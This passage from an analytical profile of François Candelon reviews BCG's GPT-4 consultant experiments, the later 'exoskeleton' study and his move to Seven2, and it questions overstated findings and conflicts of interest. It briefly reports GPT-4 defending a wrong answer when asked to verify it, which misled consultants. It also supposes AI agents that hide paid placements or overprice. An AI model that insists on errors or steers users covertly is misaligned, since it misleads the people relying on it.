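Doubling the number of supports cuts the spans to 1 and 4 metres. The bridge is much safer, yet the walker still covers 80% of the distance on the longer spans. In the same way, a bigger model makes fewer and smaller errors, but the remaining ones can still surprise people. Gans cites the BCG experiment as one motivation for this theory, so the theory can't count as independent confirmation of the experiment's results. It does explain how the exact numbers could go out of date while the problem of knowing when to trust the model remained. It also suggests showing users where the model is reliable so that they can do the rest themselves.

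### What Candelon told executives

BCG published its own account for executives within days of the working paper. *How People Can Create—and Destroy—Value with Generative AI* (Candelon, Krayer and colleagues, 2023) reported that GPT-4 had made consultants 40% better at "creative product innovation" and 23% worse at "business problem solving". Those labels are far too broad. The "business problem solving" result came from a single case, which the researchers had designed so that GPT-4 would get it wrong.

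According to the article, consultants with GPT-4 came up with better ideas for shoes, but their ideas were 41% less diverse than those of the group without AI. About 70% of the participants interviewed thought that heavy use of GPT-4 might weaken their own creativity over time.

Its boldest advice was that on tasks AI has mastered, people should treat the AI's output as a plausible final draft, check it against company rules and otherwise hardly change it. On the shoe launch, the more a consultant's answer differed from GPT-4's draft, the lower it tended to rank, by about 17 percentile points for every 10% of difference. But nobody had randomly assigned consultants to edit or not to edit. Those who wrote poor prompts may have received poor drafts and rewritten them for that reason, in which case the editing did not cause the low rankings.

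The advice is safe only for people who know that a task lies inside the frontier, and in the brand case trained consultants had failed to notice that theirs lay outside it. In *Why collaboration with generative AI is so tricky*, an October 2023 Fortune column, Candelon, Krayer and colleagues suggested, as a partial answer, that each department set up a "generative AI lab" to test new models on its own tasks and keep testing as the models change. They said people should then move to work beyond the frontier. Marketers, for instance, would write less copy and spend more time deciding which products to launch.

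The lab is a sensible idea and follows directly from the experiment. The column's other main recommendation is that companies build an advantage by feeding AI their own data. That may be good advice, but the experiment did not test it.

By January 2024 Candelon was putting more emphasis on quality control. He told CXOTalk that companies redesigning their work around AI would be "in deep trouble" if they did not leave enough time for it. He had been surprised that people trained as critical thinkers could not tell when the tool was helping them and when it was hurting them. He also suggested reversing the usual order, so that people first come up with varied ideas and AI then improves them.

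Candelon and Lakhani disagreed about how the consultants felt. Candelon said they saw themselves as augmented, not threatened, and looked forward to more interesting work. Lakhani remembered a consultant in an early trial who had needed two hours for a task, then did it in 20 minutes with ChatGPT and said it felt like junk food. That remark led the team to bring in Kellogg and Lifshitz, who specialise in interviews, and the researchers eventually talked to more than 500 participants. Candelon conceded that workers in other jobs might be less enthusiastic.

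### Cyborgs, centaurs and self-automators

The experiment's software had recorded everything the consultants typed and every reply, which gave the group material for further papers. Candelon and six colleagues, including Randazzo and Lifshitz, wrote a 2025 working paper on how people divided the work with GPT-4. The paper covers nearly 5,000 exchanges between GPT-4 and 244 consultants, the same number who had GPT-4 for the brand case. Candelon presented its findings in another Fortune column, *Are you a cyborg, a centaur, or a self-automator?* (Candelon, Kellogg and colleagues, 2026).

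The researchers found three styles of working with GPT-4. "Cyborgs", 60% of the consultants, used it at every stage, arguing with it and asking it to check itself. "Centaurs", 14%, kept control of the analysis and used GPT-4 for selected pieces, such as learning about the industry or polishing their own text. "Self-automators", 27%, handed over the whole job and accepted the result with few or no changes. The 2023 working paper had described only cyborgs and centaurs because it had looked at people who used AI successfully. Mollick suggested those two names.

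Centaurs chose the right brand most often. Cyborgs wrote equally persuasive memos but were more easily misled, and some asked GPT-4 to verify a wrong answer and were convinced when it defended that answer. Candelon and his co-authors recommend the centaur style where accuracy matters most. However, the consultants chose their own styles, and only about 34 were centaurs. Confident analysts may keep control of a problem because they can already solve it, in which case they would have done well in any style. Assigning styles at random would show whether the style itself improves accuracy.

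The column's claims about learning need even more caution. It reports that cyborgs gained skill with AI, centaurs deepened their business knowledge and self-automators gained neither. The case lasted an hour at most, which is very little time to build or lose expertise.

In 2023 Candelon told executives that people should treat AI's output as nearly final on tasks it does well, including product launches. By 2026 his advice had changed, and he and his co-authors wanted companies to reserve that way of working for "truly routine tasks" where nobody needs to learn anything, a description few companies would apply to a product launch.

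## A second experiment and the move to Seven2: 2024 to 2026

In the 2023 experiment, BCG's consultants did the kind of work they already knew how to do. A second experiment tested whether generative AI would let them do work they had never trained for. BCG ran it in March and April 2024, in Candelon's last months as head of the institute, and published the results that September, after he had left.

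### Consultants as data scientists

*GenAI as an Exoskeleton*, by Wiles, Krayer and six others, with Candelon listed last, reports that BCG emailed all its consultants and 986 signed up. The researchers randomly gave half the volunteers ChatGPT with GPT-4 and trained them for 15 to 20 minutes in using it on technical problems. They trained the other half to use Google, the programmers' help site Stack Overflow and similar resources. Each person had 90 minutes for each of two tasks, drawn at random from three, and 487 people finished both (BCG gives the figure as 480). Another 44 BCG data scientists did the same tasks without AI to set a benchmark.

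For the coding task, the consultants had to write a Python program to clean and merge two sets of sales data and find the top five customers. More than 60% of them had never coded or knew only the basics. In the statistics task, participants had to find mistakes in an AI-written plan for predicting which couples would take out a mortgage, and interpret the results of predictive models. In the prediction task, they had to build a forecasting model from old international football results and judge whether it was reliable enough to base investments on. BCG's data scientists wrote the tasks with economic researchers at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, so that ChatGPT would be useful but would answer wrongly on its own.

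On a scale where the data scientists' average is 100 and an answer with no merit gets 0, the results were:

| Task | Without GPT-4 | With GPT-4 | Gain | Competent coders with GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 37 | 86 | 49 | 95 |
| Statistics | 68 | 88 | 20 | 95 |
| Prediction | 57 | 74 | 17 | 80 |

The widely quoted gain of 49 percentage points therefore applies only to coding. (The abstract gives 18 points for prediction, probably because of rounding.) Only five people wrote a fully correct program, all of them with GPT-4, so the coding score is the share of ten steps that a person got right.

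Wiles and colleagues write that the consultants with GPT-4 coded as well as the data scientists. They mean that the consultants averaged 14 points lower, but the gap was too uncertain to rule out a tie. With so few data scientists in the comparison, this is weak evidence that the two groups were equal. The consultants were clearly behind on the other two tasks.

Many different models would have been reasonable for the prediction task, so the researchers measured how close each consultant's forecasts came to those of the nearest data scientist. This treats the data scientists' forecasts as correct, so the score shows whether a consultant worked like a specialist, not how accurate the forecasts were. In its article for executives, *GenAI Doesn't Just Increase Productivity. It Expands Capabilities*, BCG warned that ChatGPT tended to misread this task when people pasted it in whole, and that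 ChatGPT users were more likely to be misled than people working without it. ChatGPT users still scored higher on average.

GPT-4 Turbo, a model similar to the one the consultants used, graded the answers that had no simple right or wrong. A data scientist checked the grading, but a model may give higher scores to text that a similar model helped to write, and this could have inflated the statistics result in particular.

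Every author had a tie to a company that profits from AI. Six of them, including Candelon, worked or had worked at BCG. Pamela Mishkin worked at OpenAI. The lead author, Emma Wiles of Boston University, was the only academic, and BCG was paying her as a consultant while the experiment ran. The authors disclose these ties and used the same safeguards as in 2023, random assignment and preregistration. The ties matter more for the choice of tasks and the advice BCG drew from the results than for the results themselves.

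### What stayed when the tool went away

After the tasks, everyone answered five technical questions without ChatGPT, such as the chance of getting three heads in three coin tosses. The consultants who had used GPT-4 did no better than the rest. BCG also reports that people who had done the coding task scored the same as those who had not. Up to three hours of data science work with GPT-4 therefore did not measurably improve the consultants' knowledge of the subject. The test was crude, with only five questions, and the participants did not know it was coming. People who deliberately studied the subject over months might well do better.

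GPT-4's users did end up more confident in it. The researchers described seven problems and asked how likely GPT-4 was to solve each one. For the four it could not solve, which included picking the next move in noughts and crosses, its users rated its chances 5 to 10 percentage points higher than the other group did. The two groups had been about equally confident beforehand. This is better evidence of the overconfidence that Candelon and his co-authors had suspected in 2023, though the experiment doesn't show how much of the effect came from the training and how much from the hours of use that followed.

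Scores rose in this experiment, whereas GPT-4 made consultants perform worse on the 2023 brand case. The likeliest explanation is the difference in how well they could do each task unaided. Most could solve the brand case, so a bad suggestion could spoil a good answer. Few could write much Python, so even a partly wrong program was much better than none.

### The exoskeleton

*GenAI as an 'exoskeleton'* (Candelon, Krayer and colleagues, 2024), a Fortune column from October, compares generative AI to a frame that people wear to lift more than their muscles could manage. Workers can do things with AI that were out of their reach, but they are no more capable than before once they stop using it. Candelon and colleagues advised companies that are hiring to judge a worker and the AI together, instead of asking what the worker can do alone. They thought the biggest gains would go to smaller companies,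 which struggle to recruit specialists. They expected similar results in marketing, product development, graphic design and legal services.

Three data tasks are limited evidence for such a broad claim. BCG's own article notes that consultants regularly clean data with other software, so they knew roughly what a correct result should look like even though they couldn't write the code. A marketing manager who asks ChatGPT for a contract may not know what a correct one looks like and, unlike someone wearing a real exoskeleton, may be unable to tell whether the tool has worked.

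Candelon and colleagues acknowledge that workers must check what the AI produces, that checking takes some expertise, and that a specialist may have to do it. They advise companies that can't find even a few specialists to weigh the risks and perhaps keep to simpler work. But those are the smaller companies that were supposed to gain most, so the caveat removes a large part of the promised benefit.

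The column also overstates one result by saying that consultants with coding experience matched the data scientists "across all data-related tasks", when they were 20 points behind on prediction. It describes Wiles only as an assistant professor and does not mention her work for BCG.

A harder problem is that the data scientists used as the benchmark worked without AI, while a company that buys ChatGPT for its generalists will presumably let its specialists use it too. The experiment didn't test data scientists with GPT-4, so employers can't use the results to judge how much worse a generalist would be in practice. The models have also changed, and a current one could probably do all three tasks with little help. That would leave the generalist mainly with checking the work, the part of the job he or she is least prepared for.

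### From BCG to Seven2

In June 2024 BCG named Nikolaus Lang, a senior partner in Munich who had joined the firm in 1998, as the institute's new head. Lang's subjects included geopolitics, trade and the future of transport. In one sentence of its announcement, BCG credited Candelon with "pioneering research" on generative AI with academics at Harvard and elsewhere. It gave no reason for the change.

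Seven2 announced in July that it had hired him. Formerly Apax Partners in France, Seven2 is a mid-sized private equity firm. It raises money from investors, buys large stakes in companies and tries to sell them at a profit some years later. PE Insights' *Seven2 launches €1.6bn flagship fund* (2025) reports that it has €5.2 billion in assets and nearly 100 professionals in Paris, Milan, Amsterdam and Munich.

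Candelon became partner for value creation and portfolio monitoring. Value creation means making a company worth more between its purchase and its sale, and monitoring means checking that it keeps to its plan. The partner in charge works with the company's managers, who still run it. According to Seven2, the job covers growth strategy, day-to-day processes and, where necessary, restructuring. Candelon leads a team of three and can call on more than fifteen senior advisers and board members.

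Eddie Misrahi, then Seven2's chairman, said that AI had to be central to any company's strategy for the next three to five years, and that with Candelon the firm would go "from AI bashing to AI acting". Candelon said AI and sustainability would be central to competitive advantage in the coming decade. According to Seven2's profile of him, he wanted to bring his experience to entrepreneurs, he thinks the "scientific approach" of his research suits the new job, and colleagues can expect him to quote Confucius.

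Those reasons are typical of a press release, but the move clearly changed the incentives Candelon works under. Clients pay BCG for advice, and it can take years to learn whether the advice was good. Seven2 earns the most when it sells a company for more than it paid, so it can lose money if Candelon is wrong about AI.

### Exit animals and elephants

He gives his fullest account of the work in an undated interview, *Inside Seven2's Value Engine*. Seven2 and a company's managers plan backwards from the sale. They agree on what he calls the "exit animal", a picture of the company they want to offer buyers, and choose two or three priorities for getting there. In the first year they put the basics in place, such as financial reporting, cybersecurity and an assessment of the leadership, and programmes specific to the company follow. Each company is reviewed against the exit plan every year,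 and if it is off track, the team holds "corkscrew sessions" to find the cause quickly.

He wants companies using AI to hunt "elephants, not rabbits", meaning that they should rebuild a few large processes instead of spreading money across small trials. He measures results by EBITDA, a company's earnings before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation. Buyers often price a company as a multiple of its EBITDA, which explains why he prefers large projects. Suppose a company earns €10 million a year and similar companies sell for ten times earnings, so it is worth €100 million. If rebuilding its customer service adds €2 million a year, the price rises by €20 million, provided that the buyer expects the gain to last. A trial that saves €50,000 a year adds only €500,000 to the price and may take up almost as much of the managers' attention.

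The arithmetic is sound, but Candelon's own research is a reason to be careful with it. In both BCG experiments, capable people misjudged what GPT-4 could do, and he recommended testing labs after the first and pilot projects after the second. A small trial can show that a task lies outside the frontier before a company rebuilds the whole process. Although the slogan omits it, he may mean only that trials should lead to something large, which would fit his earlier advice.

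The only public evidence on whether Seven2's use of AI has worked comes from Candelon and the firm, and it includes no measured result from AI at a named company. He says in the interview that the firm has "reengineered core processes with AI", but he gives significant increases in EBITDA as a target, not a result. The one success he names is Routin, which Seven2 sold at a premium to a fund with a sustainability mandate. He credits that to the company's environmental record, not AI, but a single sale after a competitive auction can't show why the buyer paid extra.

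Private equity firms rarely publish such figures and have commercial reasons to keep them private. But Candelon, who praises the scientific approach, has an unusual opportunity to run experiments at Seven2. The firm owns many companies, and it could introduce the same AI system in some branches or offices a few months before others and compare the results. It already scores each company's readiness for AI every year, using a framework from the French association Hub France IA. Those scores would be more useful alongside profits, since a company can be well prepared for AI and earn nothing from it.

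Seven2 kept its emphasis on AI after Misrahi handed over to Thomas de Villeneuve in July 2025. In December 2025 it bought a majority of ILLUIN Technology, a French company that builds AI systems for large businesses (Seven2, 2025). Seven2 therefore now profits from selling AI as well as from using it, which readers of Candelon's columns on AI adoption should know. In March 2026 it hired Francesco Carducci as director of AI to work with Candelon. Carducci had been a partner at BCG X, the BCG technology unit that supplied the data scientists for the 2024 experiment. According to Seven2 (2026), his job is to design and implement AI programmes for the portfolio companies.

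Candelon remains partly involved in research as an executive fellow at Harvard, a title that usually goes to practitioners rather than career academics. He says the post helps him follow new developments in AI. Much of his public speaking is now to other investors. IPEM listed him as a speaker at its 2026 private equity event, and in a conference interview, IQPC's *Playbooks to "Exit Animals"*, he repeats the advice about elephants and recommends agreeing on the exit within the first 100 days.

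### Agents, prices and robots

Fortune lists 15 columns by Candelon from April 2025 to November 2026. They cover a wider range of subjects than his job, including Europe's AI talent, company benchmarks and the limits of generative AI. The latest, *The jagged frontier gets a body* (Candelon and Asséo, 2026), applies the jagged frontier idea from the 2023 experiment to robots and predicts that physical AI "will spread task by task".

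Candelon's main concern in 2026 was how companies, customers and workers would divide the money AI makes, and none of the 15 titles mentions job losses. He wrote four columns on prices and economics with Paul-Louis Andres and Augustin Manchon, beginning in June with *Your AI is already setting prices*. The November column, *AI agents are deciding who captures the value*, is about AI agents, programs that carry out tasks such as shopping on a person's behalf. An agent returns a short list of products, and the shopper can't see what it left out or whether a seller paid for a place.

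The column takes its figures from other sources. Volunteers who ordered the same dozen eggs from one Washington supermarket through the delivery service Instacart saw four prices, from $3.99 to $4.79. Researchers at Oxford studied 258 Uber drivers in Britain and found that their hourly earnings, adjusted for inflation, fell from over £22 to just over £19 after Uber introduced a new pricing algorithm in 2023, while passengers paid more. Uber said it did not recognise the figures.

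Instacart was running price tests and Uber was using pricing software, so neither case involves an agent. The cases show what a company can do when it alone sees both sides of a sale, and agents may or may not make that worse. Candelon and colleagues call the whole gap in egg prices a transfer from shoppers to the seller, but that holds only if everyone would otherwise have paid $3.99. If the single price would have been $4.40, some shoppers paid less than they otherwise would have.

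He asked the same question about the internet giants in 2017. He now has a stake in the answer, because a private equity firm gains when its companies keep more of the value that would otherwise go to their customers.

The column calls in practice for someone to answer for what an AI system does. Two of its three authors use the term "functional innocence" for the alternative, in which each person in a chain makes a defensible choice and nobody feels responsible for the outcome. In the Seven2 interview, Candelon says he wants agents to become "the operating system of companies", directing work across departments. A company organised that way would have very long chains of such decisions. If its agents raised prices too far or refused the wrong customers, the managers could blame the software, the supplier could blame the instructions, and the owner could say that it had only asked for higher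 earnings.
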